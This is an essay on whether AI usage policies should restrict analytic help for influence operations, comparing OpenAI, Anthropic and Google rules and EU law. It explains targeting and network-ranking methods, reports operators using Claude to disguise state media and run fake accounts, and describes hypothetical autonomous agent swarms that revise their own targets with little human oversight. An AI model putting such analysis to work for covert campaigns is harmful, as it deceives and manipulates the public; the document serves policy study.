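# Should AI usage policies restrict analytic help for influence operations, or only propaganda content?

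## What influence operations are and what analysis they need

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion or political outcomes that hides who is behind it or how it is coordinated. The operator, who runs it, might be a government, a party, a state broadcaster or a marketing firm with a paying client. The familiar product is propaganda, such as a fake local news site or a hundred accounts for invented citizens that all post the same opinion in the same week. Operations also need analysis, first to decide whom to reach, through which accounts and when, and afterwards to work out whether the propaganda made any difference.

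AI language models can help with all of this. The companies that run them, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), publish usage policies that set out what people may use the models for. A policy can restrict content help, where the model produces the posts, articles, comments, images or scripts that audiences see. It can also restrict analytic help, where the model helps decide whom to reach, through whom, when and how. Restrictions on analytic help are harder to justify, because health campaigns, charities and ordinary election candidates need the same analysis. The question here is whether companies should restrict it anyway, and on what grounds.

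### Hidden and open persuasion

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines influence operations as efforts to manipulate public discourse "with the intent to deceive, distort, or covertly influence", typically while concealing their origin, sponsorship or coordination. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines them as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Concealment is central to both definitions, but only Anthropic's, which treats it as typical rather than required, leaves room for an operation that distorts without hiding its sponsor.

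An influence operation does not have to use false information, according to the *FAQs* of the DISARM Foundation, a non-profit that maintains a shared vocabulary for describing these campaigns. The Russian campaign in OpenAI's report, for example, deceived readers about who ran its website and why, but the site carried real scholarship, and 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled were copies of work published elsewhere.

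Open advocacy, advertising and public diplomacy also try to change minds, sometimes with a lot of money and skill, but their sponsors identify themselves. The European Union now legally requires political advertisers to do so. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* gives 10 October 2025 as the date the rules took full effect. *Transparency & Targeting of Political Advertising Regulation*, a summary by the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, lists what a sponsor must disclose: its identity, the election or referendum concerned, the amount paid and any targeting techniques. An open campaign may therefore analyse its audience quite closely, so long as voters can find out who paid and how the ads reached them. Public diplomacy, in which a government addresses a foreign public in its own name, can also involve audience analysis. The British government's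 guidance for international campaigns, published by Government Communications, recommends using local audience insights.

The same article can be public diplomacy on one website and part of an influence operation on another. A state broadcaster operates openly, but Anthropic found operators using Claude to remove the state's name from republished material so that it would pass as independent reporting.

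### The stages of an operation

*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, by the Meta investigators Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), gives one of the more detailed accounts of how influence operations unfold. It describes a kill chain, a security term for a sequence of steps that defenders can interrupt. The ten steps are acquiring assets (accounts, websites, even offices), disguising them, gathering information, coordinating and planning, testing platform defences, evading detection, indiscriminate engagement, targeted engagement, compromising other people's accounts, and surviving a takedown.

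The main alternative is DISARM, whose users include the European Union, the United Nations and NATO, according to the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework*. It groups sixteen tactics into four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. Only one tactic, Develop Content, is directly about making material, though Develop Narratives is closely related. Nimmo and Hutchins have no link for writing. The number of headings doesn't measure how many hours each activity takes, but professional investigators evidently see a lot in operations besides text.

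The two schemes boil down to six stages, and a model could help at each of them.

| Stage | Content help | Analytic help |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Little, beyond wording the plan | Goals, themes, timing, staffing |
| Choosing audiences | None | Dividing a population, mapping its networks |
| Building accounts | Biographies, profile pictures | Deciding which personas suit which audience |
| Producing content | Posts, articles, images, translations | Matching themes to audiences |
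| Distributing it | Replies, captions | Choosing channels, timing and influencers |
| Measuring results | Little | Tracking reach, comparing it with the goals |

The order of these steps is less fixed than it looks in a table. DISARM places audience analysis in the planning phase, before an operator sets up accounts. Nimmo and Hutchins put the accounts first, reasoning that anyone researching people on social media probably needs one.

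Operators also skip stages. Nimmo and Hutchins describe the links as modular, and they distinguish indiscriminate from targeted engagement largely by whether operators think about their audience. They call indiscriminate engagement "post and pray". One Russian operation, for example, posted a blog about European politics on a forum for Pakistan's civil service. Nimmo and Hutchins hope that disrupting one tactic can disrupt a whole operation. That can happen if the operator depends on the tactic, but a model's refusal to analyse audiences doesn't hinder an operator who never analysed them.

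Some help is neither content help nor analytic help. Anthropic found operators using Claude to write the software that ran their fake accounts, which is neither a message nor a decision about whom to reach. Other requests combine the two. If an operator asks for one story rewritten for five audiences, the rewriting is content help, and choosing which audience gets which version is analytic help.

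### The four kinds of analytic help

**Audience targeting** means dividing a population into groups, or down to individuals, and choosing which message each receives. These two steps are easy to confuse. A blood donation service might first separate people who have never given blood from people who gave once and stopped. It might then reassure the first group about needles and send the second the address of the nearest clinic. DISARM also separates the steps, with Target Audience Analysis for studying people's locations, political affiliations and finances, and Microtarget for using that analysis to direct content.

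**Network mapping** charts who is connected to whom to find communities and the accounts that link them. **Influencer ranking** orders people or accounts by how useful they would be for spreading a message. The ranking often starts from the map and depends heavily on what the analyst counts.

In an example with six accounts in one town, A, B and C post about gardening, and E and F post about cycling. D's owner likes both topics and reposts all three gardeners, and E and F read D's posts. A post spreads from one account to those that repost it, then to others that repost it from them.

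| Account | Who reposts it | In-degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 2 |
| B | A, D | 2 | 0 |
| C | A, D | 2 | 0 |
| D | E, F | 2 | 6 |
| E | F | 1 | 0 |
| F | E | 1 | 0 |

In-degree is the number of accounts that repost a given account directly. A has the highest, at three. Betweenness is the number of routes that run through an account. For every ordered pair of other accounts, the analyst finds the shortest path a post could take from the first to the second, and gives a point to each account in between. If several shortest paths tie, they share the point. D scores six because posts from any of the three gardeners can reach either of the two cyclists only through D. A scores two, for carrying posts from B to C and from C to B.

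The two measures rank different accounts first. If A closes its account, B and C stop seeing each other's posts, but both can still reach the cyclists. If D closes its account, gardening posts no longer reach the cyclists. Somebody who wants to reach gardeners would therefore go to A, and somebody who wants a message to pass between the groups would need D, even though D has no more direct reposters than B or C.

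The gap also appears in real networks. Shi and Salmon (2018), in *Identifying Opinion Leaders to Promote Organ Donation on Social Media*, mapped the reposting of 206 popular messages about organ donation across a network of 505,047 accounts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Among accounts that others had reposted, the correlation between in-degree and betweenness was only 0.117, where 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relation and 0 would mean none. Medical professionals influenced their direct connections, but medical knowledge did not predict influence across the whole network.

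Picking the most popular people can go wrong for a related reason. In schools, popular children tend to cluster together, as *Identifying Influence Agents That Promote Physical Activity* explains, so a health programme that recruits them may not reach anyone outside their circle. Who appears influential can also depend on the data used. In *The Usefulness of Web-Based Communication Data for Social Network Health Interventions*, Blok, Simoski and colleagues (2023) identified the most influential 15% of pupils in 21 Dutch school classes twice, once from the private messages they sent and once from questionnaires. The two selections overlapped by only about a quarter.

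**Campaign planning** means setting an operation's goals, themes, timing, staffing and measures of success. Open campaigns do this too. Government Communications' *OASIS*, the planning framework for British government communicators, has five steps: objectives, audience, strategy, implementation and evaluation. Its structure is nearly the same as that of DISARM's four phases, but an open campaign, such as a health ministry's, can leave out elements such as DISARM's tactic for avoiding takedown.

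### Dual use and uplift

A capability is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. All four kinds of analytic help are dual-use, and their misuse is harder to recognize than misuse of content generation because the purpose need not appear in the request. A request for fifty posts by fifty imaginary citizens is suspicious in itself, but a request to rank accounts by betweenness looks the same whether it comes from an organ donation charity or a troll farm.

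How much a restriction achieves depends on uplift, which Anthropic describes as how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it. Anthropic looks at uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. For judging a usage policy, it is more useful to compare the model with the operator's next best tool than with no AI, because a refusal takes away only what the operator could not do with that other tool.

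For some analytic tasks, there are very good alternatives to an AI model. Shi and Salmon computed their rankings with igraph, and Blok and colleagues used NetworkX, both of which are free software packages. A model saves some time for an operator who has a competent programmer, but it may enable an operator without one to do the analysis at all. Uplift therefore varies with the operator as well as the task. It also shrinks as alternatives improve, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's monitoring.

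### How far an operation spread

Investigators usually grade operations on the six-category scale that Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). Category One content stays in one community on one platform. Category Two content reaches several platforms or several communities, but not both. Category Three content reaches several communities on several platforms. Mainstream media amplify a Category Four operation, and celebrities or political candidates amplify a Category Five operation. A Category Six operation triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

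Both companies use the scale. OpenAI put the Russian campaign at the low end of Category Three. The scale is especially useful because researchers can apply it as soon as they find an operation, using evidence that others can check.

However, the scale measures spread, not effect. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that influence can be measured only by a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened otherwise. Network maps and platform metrics are steps toward measuring it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) adds the narrower criticism that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but works poorly where wide exposure was never the aim.

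That complaint matters a good deal for analytic help, because careful targeting is often meant to reach fewer people. An operator who found and persuaded the forty people who mattered to a local decision could still be rated Category One. A low score is decent evidence that a campaign seeking a mass audience failed, but much weaker evidence that the analysis behind a narrow campaign did no harm.

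### The layers of control

Companies enforce their usage policies at several points. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives a fairly full account of how one company does this.

The written policy comes first because it defines misuse. Anthropic then trains the model to recognise and decline some harmful requests, so it can refuse within the conversation with no human involved. Classifiers, which are models set up to detect particular violations, also check conversations automatically as they happen. When one flags a likely problem, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether.

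The last layer applies to accounts. Anthropic's staff investigate patterns of violations and can warn or ban users. In the second half of 2025, banned users filed about 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3% of the number appealed. Those figures cover bans of every kind, and the company was reviewing its own decisions, so they are a poor guide to how often it bans an innocent analyst.

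For analytic help, the important difference between these layers is how much information each one uses. A trained refusal is based only on what the user has put into the conversation, and a single request for a ranked list provides little evidence, whereas account-level monitoring can use weeks of activity. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries together, and it says automated influence operations may look like a violation only in aggregate.

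An AI company may detect an influence operation while the operator is still planning the campaign and choosing targets, earlier than social media companies, which generally find it after its posts are circulating. Anthropic can no longer see an operation once it goes live, and relies on outside researchers and other companies to learn what happened next.

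## What AI companies' rules cover now

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules that go beyond propaganda content. OpenAI forbids people to use its models to decide which voters should get which campaign message, even if the campaign is honest. Anthropic had a similar ban for about fourteen months, dropped it in November 2026, and now mostly judges campaigns by whether they are deceptive. Google has no specific rule on the subject. All three also limit what users may do with data about individuals, and these privacy clauses restrict some analytic help that the political clauses don't mention.

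OpenAI's ban is function-based, meaning it restricts a kind of task regardless of the user's purpose. Anthropic now relies mainly on a deception-based rule, which restricts any task serving a campaign that hides its source or fakes support.

### OpenAI's ban on matching voters to messages

OpenAI's earliest rules in this area covered content. In February 2021, for example, OpenAI clarified that developers could not build tweet and Instagram generators. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026 and ban political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting. The ban is one line, unchanged from OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). The latest revision dealt with other matters, such as using OpenAI's models to train competing ones.

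OpenAI defines campaigning only in a help article, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Most of the banned uses fit that definition: mass emails and texts, robocalls, personalised ads and public chatbots. The article also bans one purely analytic use, "assessing which individual voter, donor, supporter, or audience should receive which campaign message".

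OpenAI allows much of the analysis that comes before that step. Campaigns may use its models to summarise polling, organise data, look for trends and prepare planning documents. They may also brainstorm narrative themes, as long as a person delivers them. A campaign can therefore use a model to study the electorate, but not to choose who should get a leaflet about pensions. The ban mentions audiences as well as individuals, so a campaign can't get around it by sorting voters into groups first. OpenAI also bans individualised or segmented messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent".

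OpenAI's wording is inconsistent, though. It introduces its list of prohibitions as examples of "creation or automated distribution", but the list includes choosing recipients, which is neither. It also suggests that campaigns ask themselves whether they are building a workflow that creates messaging at scale or automates its delivery. Volunteers who had written four leaflets and planned to deliver them by hand would pass that test, but they would break the listed prohibition if they had a model choose a leaflet for each neighbourhood. The stricter reading is probably right, since OpenAI also says without qualification that no one may use its services to determine which individuals should receive particular messages. But a campaign manager could easily miss the rule, because in the October 2026 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI describes its restriction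 as a ban on scaled messaging, lists planning among the permitted uses, and doesn't mention targeting.

The ban applies to every user, including people with no connection to an official campaign, but it covers a much narrower range of subjects. A covert campaign to weaken support for sanctions, or to improve a foreign government's image, need not advocate for any candidate, party or ballot measure, even by implication. OpenAI would have to use its general bans on deceit, impersonation and lobbying against such a campaign. It therefore has a function-based rule for elections, but needs evidence of what the user is trying to do for most other influence operations.

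OpenAI's stated reason for restricting campaign uses has changed. Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI said it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion, and barred applications for campaigning and lobbying until it knew more. In its current help article, OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Research could settle the first concern, but it is less clear what would settle the second, or who would decide that everyone had adapted.

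### Anthropic's move from campaigning to deception

In *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, Rijo (2026) lists the five versions of Anthropic's policy and their dates. The oldest, Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), already barred businesses from "creating targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums", and from political advocacy and lobbying generally. A separate clause barred all users from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the industry's term for groups of accounts that work together while misleading people about who they are.

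In June 2024 the campaigning ban became universal and extremely broad. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) forbade users to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Taken literally, this would rule out help with a letter to the local paper in favour of a bus lane. The political clauses no longer referred to targeting voters, although Anthropic later said that its spring 2024 update had addressed voter targeting. The simplest explanation is that the ban on all campaigning already covered choosing which voters to target, so the company didn't need a separate clause.

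According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), users complained that the blanket ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. In response, the company allowed most political work from 15 September 2025 and listed what it still prohibited. Because campaigning was now generally permitted, the company had to state any ban on targeting explicitly, and the new text barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data".

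That rule was function-based, so even an honest candidate who disclosed everything would have broken it by asking Claude to pick messages for particular voters. It was narrower than OpenAI's because it covered only targeting based on data about individuals. Choosing one message for a whole district, or for renters in general, was arguably allowed. Anthropic described the prohibited activity as "misleading or invasive", which suggests that privacy was at least part of the motivation.

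The clause explicitly banning targeting lasted until 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published five weeks earlier, describes the change as refocusing the elections section, and most of the wider update as clarifying existing rules. But removing the explicit ban was more than a clarification.

The same update created a section called "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity". Anthropic says it had seen state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It had already banned this, but the rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section covers commercial as well as political deception. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, users may not:

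- operate fake personas, accounts or news outlets to mislead people
- hide who is sponsoring a message meant to influence the public or officials
- spread content through supposedly independent outlets to hide its common source
- plant content of disguised origin where search engines and AI systems look for answers
- build or contribute to tools, systems or infrastructure for deceptive campaigns
- sell or raise money for any of this as a service

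The item on tools matters most for analytic help. A program that schedules posts for a hundred fake accounts may contain no propaganda, so a rule about content would not cover it, but Anthropic bans "tools, systems, or infrastructure designed to facilitate or enable deceptive campaigns". Software that ranked influencers for a covert campaign would presumably count too, though it is less clear that a single ranked list written in a chat is a tool or a system. Anthropic introduces each of its lists with "This includes", so an activity can break the rules without appearing on one. In practice the section probably covers any analytic help for a campaign that Anthropic knows to be deceptive. But no item names choosing an audience, ranking influencers or planning a campaign, so Anthropic's staff would first have to establish that the campaign was deceptive.

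The rule on voter suppression also now covers more than content. The 2025 version barred users from creating content designed to suppress turnout through deception or intimidation. The current version also bars spreading such content and behaviour with the same aim, which seems to include choosing which voters to mislead.

Meanwhile, Anthropic loosened one rule on content. Its 2025 policy required anyone who automatically generated content for an outside audience to have a human review it and to disclose the use of AI. Rijo points out that this use is no longer on Anthropic's high-risk list. An openly automated news site therefore faces fewer requirements than before, although the ban on sites that pose as independent outlets is now more detailed.

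Anthropic also now needs only to suspect a violation before it acts. According to Rijo's comparison of the two enforcement clauses, the earlier one reserved the right to act if the company learned of a violation. Anthropic has added warnings and usage limits to the possible penalties, so a suspicion doesn't have to end in a ban. The lower threshold makes a deception-based rule easier to enforce, since an operator will rarely admit to hiding a sponsor, but it also puts honest analysts at more risk of a mistaken penalty. Cybersecurity and life sciences users can apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes, but Anthropic names no such programme for political consultants or charities.

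Anthropic may adjust its restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI may exempt specific partners case by case. Neither company's policy lists covert persuasion among the approved uses. Still, governments run many influence operations, so it would be useful to know whether any of these contracts address them.

### Profiles, dossiers and scores

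Anthropic's current policy no longer has the targeting clause, so the main limits on open campaigns that use Claude to analyse people are now in its sections on privacy and surveillance. Four clauses in the policy are relevant.

The clause on profiles bars users from combining personal data to "build profiles of individuals for sale, licensing, or disclosure to third parties", but only if those individuals have not knowingly agreed and the profiles serve another use that the policy prohibits. The clause does not cover a party that profiles voters for its own use, or a data broker who supplies an honest campaign.

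Under the clause on dossiers, users may not "compile dossiers or aggregate personal information" if their purpose is harassment, intimidation, surveillance or some other harm to the people concerned. This plainly covers an operator who wants material to intimidate a journalist, but it applies much less clearly to one who wants to flatter the journalist into repeating a story.

The clause on **tracking** doesn't require malice. Users may not target or track a person without consent by monitoring their "online activities, communications, or associations", and Anthropic includes analysis of data that somebody has already collected. Network mapping charts who associates with whom, so on a literal reading the clause restricts mapping named people for any purpose. Anthropic exempts journalism and aggregated or anonymised analysis, provided they don't serve a prohibited purpose. A study of how posts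 move between communities could therefore go ahead, but a chart of one activist's contacts probably could not.

The clause on **scores** bars rating individuals on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notifying them or getting their consent. The June 2024 version had no exception for notice or consent. The clause could cover influencer rankings, which often score people by who reposts them. But the usual worry about social scoring is that a government or company will grade people's conduct and treat them accordingly. Marketing agencies routinely rank influencers, and Anthropic probably doesn't want them to notify every person on the list.

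OpenAI's equivalent rule is shorter and, as written, stricter. It bars users from evaluating or classifying individuals based on their social behaviour or personal traits, and it specifically includes profiling and inferring sensitive attributes. The rule applies even if the person consents and the purpose is harmless. OpenAI repeats it at the end of the help article on campaigning, so the company evidently thinks it applies to campaigns.

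The two companies differ most clearly on inferring people's political opinions. Anthropic prohibits systems that infer them from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, but that clause doesn't cover inferring them from someone's posts. OpenAI's ban on inferring sensitive attributes isn't limited to biometric data, so if political opinions count as sensitive, as they do in European data protection law, the ban covers inferring them from posts too.

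OpenAI probably doesn't enforce its clause literally, since businesses constantly sort customers by their buying habits, which is a way of classifying individuals by behaviour. OpenAI can use the clause against an operator who is ranking or profiling people, but honest users can't easily tell where the limit is.

### Google and other developers

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no clause on voter targeting, influencer ranking or campaign planning. It prohibits deceptive actions, impersonation, misleading claims about democratic processes, and passing off generated material as solely human work. It also bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent and using personal data without legally required consent.

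Google words its rules around content even when they cover something else. The ban on tracking people, for instance, appears in a list of things that users must not do by "generating or distributing content". The enforcement page, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, gives five examples of misuse. Four concern generated content, the fifth concerns security, and none concerns political targeting. Google could still act against an operator's analysis under its ban on deceptive actions, but the wording of that ban is very general. Google also allows for exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

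Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* prohibits using the company's AI services to deceive or intentionally misinform people, or to manipulate their behaviour through subliminal techniques. The prohibition covers decisions and actions as well as content, so it could in principle apply to an operator's choice of audience. SpaceXSI, which makes Grok, says in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) that it aims to maximise users' control over the service, within the bounds of legal, responsible and safe use.

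Written terms do less to limit the use of open-weight models, because developers can't monitor how people use them. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with an acceptable use policy that banned disinformation and fake online engagement. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what the model is used for. An operator running R1 on its own computers could rank influencers or match voters to messages without breaking the licence.

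The table below compares the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a campaign that is open about its sponsor. All three ban deception in general terms, so under the written rules every cell would be "forbidden" for a covert campaign. "Conditional" means a clause restricts some ways of doing the task, and "silent" means no clause addresses it.

| Analytic help | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
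| Audience targeting | Forbidden in election campaigns | Conditional: no tracking of individuals without consent | Conditional: personal data needs any legally required consent |
| Influencer ranking | Conditional: no classifying individuals by social behaviour | Conditional: scores for social behaviour need notice or consent | Silent |
| Network mapping | Conditional: no profiling from private data without authorisation | Conditional: aggregated or anonymised, or with consent | Conditional: no monitoring of people without consent |
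| Campaign planning | Allowed | Silent | Silent |

Only one cell in the table contains an outright ban, and it applies only to elections. Campaign planning is the least restricted task. OpenAI explicitly permits it, and the other two companies have no rule against it unless the plan involves something else they prohibit. The rules on ranking and mapping come almost entirely from privacy clauses, which protect the people the data describes but not the audience that sees the message.

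### Manipulation in safety frameworks

Besides usage policies, AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions they take if a model has them. Two of these frameworks changed their treatment of manipulation in opposite directions in 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* originally tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead address the risk through its guidelines for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. This made OpenAI more reliant on its usage policy, because the one-line ban on campaigning and the help article that explains it became part of what replaced a formal test of how persuasive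 its models are.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. It set a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A model that reaches the threshold needs a safety review before release. Google's usage policy, however, had no rule on political targeting at the time.

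The DeepMind threshold concerns what a model can do to people in its own interactions with them. OpenAI's old persuasion category similarly measured how convincing a model's arguments and conversation were. Neither was designed to measure how much a model helps an operator choose an audience or find the right influencers. A model could be poor at persuading people directly but very good at identifying the few dozen people an operator should call.

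## The case for restricting analytic help itself

The first reason for a function-based rule is that a ban on writing propaganda now does little to hinder an operator. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which small open-weight models running on ordinary computers wrote short political posts in the voices of invented people. An operator who can't get propaganda from Claude or ChatGPT can get usable text elsewhere for very little money.

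The rest of an operation is harder to buy. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the experiments show what posts cost, not what a whole campaign costs. For now they expect people to supply the strategic judgement, local knowledge and access to accounts, while models supply volume and translation. Choosing audiences and organising a campaign used to need trained staff. If a model can do that work, an operator with some money but no analysts can run a campaign it couldn't have run before. Refusing to help with the analysis would then hinder that operator much more than refusing to write fifty posts.

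This part of the argument is weaker for simple tasks, because a small open-weight model that can write in the voice of a retired teacher can probably also decide whether a retired teacher should get the leaflet about pensions. Planning a campaign over several months is harder, so refusing to help with it might hurt operators more, but OpenAI explicitly allows planning.

Another argument is that true messages can do harm when they are targeted. Suppose voters in one district queued for three hours at the last election. Telling the whole town would be useful and might shame the council into opening another polling station. But if a campaign tells only its opponent's supporters, on the morning of the vote, some of them may stay at home. A content filter couldn't distinguish the two messages, because the wording is the same and the harm comes from who receives it. A rule against hidden sponsors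 wouldn't catch the targeted message either if the campaign signed it.

Finally, a company can apply a function-based rule without proving what the user intends, because it only has to recognise the task from the conversation. If a user uploads a list of 400 voters and asks which of three messages each should get, the request breaks the rule whether it comes from a charity or a troll farm.

### Who defends such rules

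OpenAI has gone furthest in practice by refusing to help anyone match voters or audiences to campaign messages. Its stated reason, that society needs more time to adapt to AI, doesn't depend on evidence that targeting works. The refusal is a precaution, and an AI company can reverse it more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

In *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of groups that support democracy abroad, argues for tighter European rules on AI in elections. It wants regulators to name the microtargeting of political ads as a form of harmful manipulation, and AI companies to restrict "hyper-personalisation" in electoral contexts. The second proposal covers features that generate content, so it would stop a model from writing 400 versions of a letter but might not stop it from deciding who gets which of three existing versions.

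Some of the most alarming descriptions of automated analysis come from researchers who don't propose restricting it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, and coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

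Much of the danger from a swarm of AI agents would come from its analytic work. The agents could map a social network, find the communities most open to a message, and adapt the message to each community's beliefs. They might run millions of small tests and share the winning versions of the message. They could also infer from people's replies how they intend to vote, then try to mobilise some and discourage others.

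Schroeder, Cha and colleagues contrast this with the Russian Internet Research Agency's human-run Twitter operation in 2016. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The 2025 paper treats this as an example of the limits human operators face in cost, pace and experimentation, which AI could remove. The figures fit that reading but don't show that better analysis would have changed anyone's vote.

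Schroeder and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of automation. At the first, people use models to write or translate. At the second, they direct a group of invented personas. At the third, agents start changing their own messages and targets, and at the fourth they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. Analytic help therefore becomes central at the third level. The researchers found no clear evidence that anyone was yet running fully autonomous swarms at scale, so a rule aimed at them would be mostly preventive.

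The remedies in the two papers are mainly for platforms and public institutions: continuous detection of coordinated accounts, stronger proof of who is posting, persuasion tests for new models, and an international observatory that would publish evidence of campaigns. The stated goal in the 2026 paper is "not to prohibit automated systems" but to make manipulation slower, more expensive and easier to detect. A ban on voter targeting would arguably fit that goal, but neither paper proposes one.

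None of these groups defends a general ban on network mapping. It would be odd for the swarm researchers to support one, since they want platforms to find hidden clusters of coordinated accounts, and investigators do that by mapping networks.

### European law on political targeting

The clearest legal precedent is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which requires political advertisers to identify themselves and restricts whom they may target, but does not regulate the content of their ads. An advertiser can therefore break the law by how it targets an ad, even if the ad is accurate and discloses its sponsor.

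The legislators' reasons resemble the argument about true messages. They wrote that campaigns can divide voters into groups and exploit each group's vulnerabilities, for instance by reaching people when they are sensitive to a certain message. They also worried about selective outreach and the fragmentation of public debate. If a party promises lower rents to tenants and higher property values to owners, each group may struggle to learn what the other was told.

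Under Article 18, anyone who uses personal data to target online political ads must meet three conditions:

- They collected the data from the person concerned, and did not buy it from a broker.
- That person gave explicit consent, separately, for political advertising.
- They do not profile people using sensitive data, such as political opinions or religious beliefs.

The ban on sensitive data applies even with consent, and it also covers guesses. An advertiser who uses browsing history to label someone a socialist has profiled them by political belief, even if the label is wrong. A separate clause prohibits targeting people the advertiser knows are at least a year below voting age.

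Article 19 also requires each targeted ad to come with information about the groups it was aimed at, the kinds of data used to choose them, and whether an AI system helped target or deliver it.

Under the newsletter exemption, parties, charities and other non-profits may write to their own members and subscribers without meeting the Article 18 conditions, but they lose the exemption if they use personal data to select who gets which message. European legislators and OpenAI have therefore singled out nearly the same step, but a European party can still take it if its supporters consent, while OpenAI's rule has no exception for consent.

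The regulation also shows that a function-based rule can still require judgments about purpose. An ad from a party or candidate counts as political unless it is purely private or commercial, but an ad from anyone else counts only if it is "liable and designed" to influence an election, voting behaviour or legislation. Somebody has to decide what the ad was designed to do, though they can judge this from its wording, timing and audience. An AI company would face the same problem with a user who called the voters "customers" and the leaflets "version A" and "version B".

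The restrictions on targeting apply to whoever controls the personal data. They don't require an AI company to refuse anything, and an operator who hides behind fake accounts is unlikely to ask anybody for consent. This is a reason for AI companies to have their own rule, since they can refuse a request immediately, while a regulator must first identify the operator.

### How Google and Meta responded

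Google and Meta both stopped selling political ads in the EU before the regulation took full effect. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Kroeber-Riel (2024) wrote that Google made this decision because the definition of political advertising was too broad for it to reliably identify the ads covered, dependable data on local elections across 27 countries was lacking, and key guidance might arrive only months before the deadline. She did not object to the limits on targeting, and noted that Google already restricted how advertisers could target election ads.

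In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta complained that the regulation's extensive restrictions would make ads less relevant, and called it "yet another threat to the principles of personalized advertising". Meta stopped delivering political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU on 6 October 2025.

Both companies had a commercial interest in criticising the law, so their statements are not neutral evidence about whether it was workable. Google's objections suggest that an unclear definition of "political" can lead a cautious company to drop the whole category. They are much weaker evidence about a targeting limit with a clear scope.

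Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta's Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025) reports that the withdrawal affected people who weren't running political campaigns, including news organisations across Europe. Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online campaigning, argues in *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU* that banning political ads favours people whose speech the platforms' algorithms already amplify. The group generally wants more transparency, so it has no obvious reason to take the platforms' side.

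*Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026), describes political ads that still appeared during Hungary's parliamentary campaign before the platforms identified them. Google also removed seven years of European political ads from its public archive before the EU had built a replacement. This left researchers with less information about targeting, nearly the opposite of what the legislators intended.

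### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, deals with manipulation more directly but covers less analysis. It bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting their vulnerabilities, if this causes significant harm. The recital that explains the ban, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also covers techniques that people are aware of but can't resist.

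The European Partnership for Democracy thinks these bans could arguably cover analysis of voter data for microtargeting. But in practice, someone would have to show that the system directly caused significant harm. It is hard to see how a regulator could show this for a ranked list of voters, when each voter received one leaflet and had many other reasons to vote as they did.

The Act also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which brings extra obligations but no ban. It excludes systems whose output voters never see, such as tools that "organise, optimise and structure political campaigns". A model that tells a campaign manager whom to visit would seem to qualify for the exclusion. A lawyer could reply that the exclusion covers only administrative and logistical help, and that choosing a message for each voter is more than logistics. Still, the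 Act is much closer than the advertising regulation to the view that companies should restrict what audiences see but not the analysis behind it.

According to Bressanelli and Bernardi, the Parliament and the member states' governments both favoured postponing these obligations from August 2026 to December 2027.

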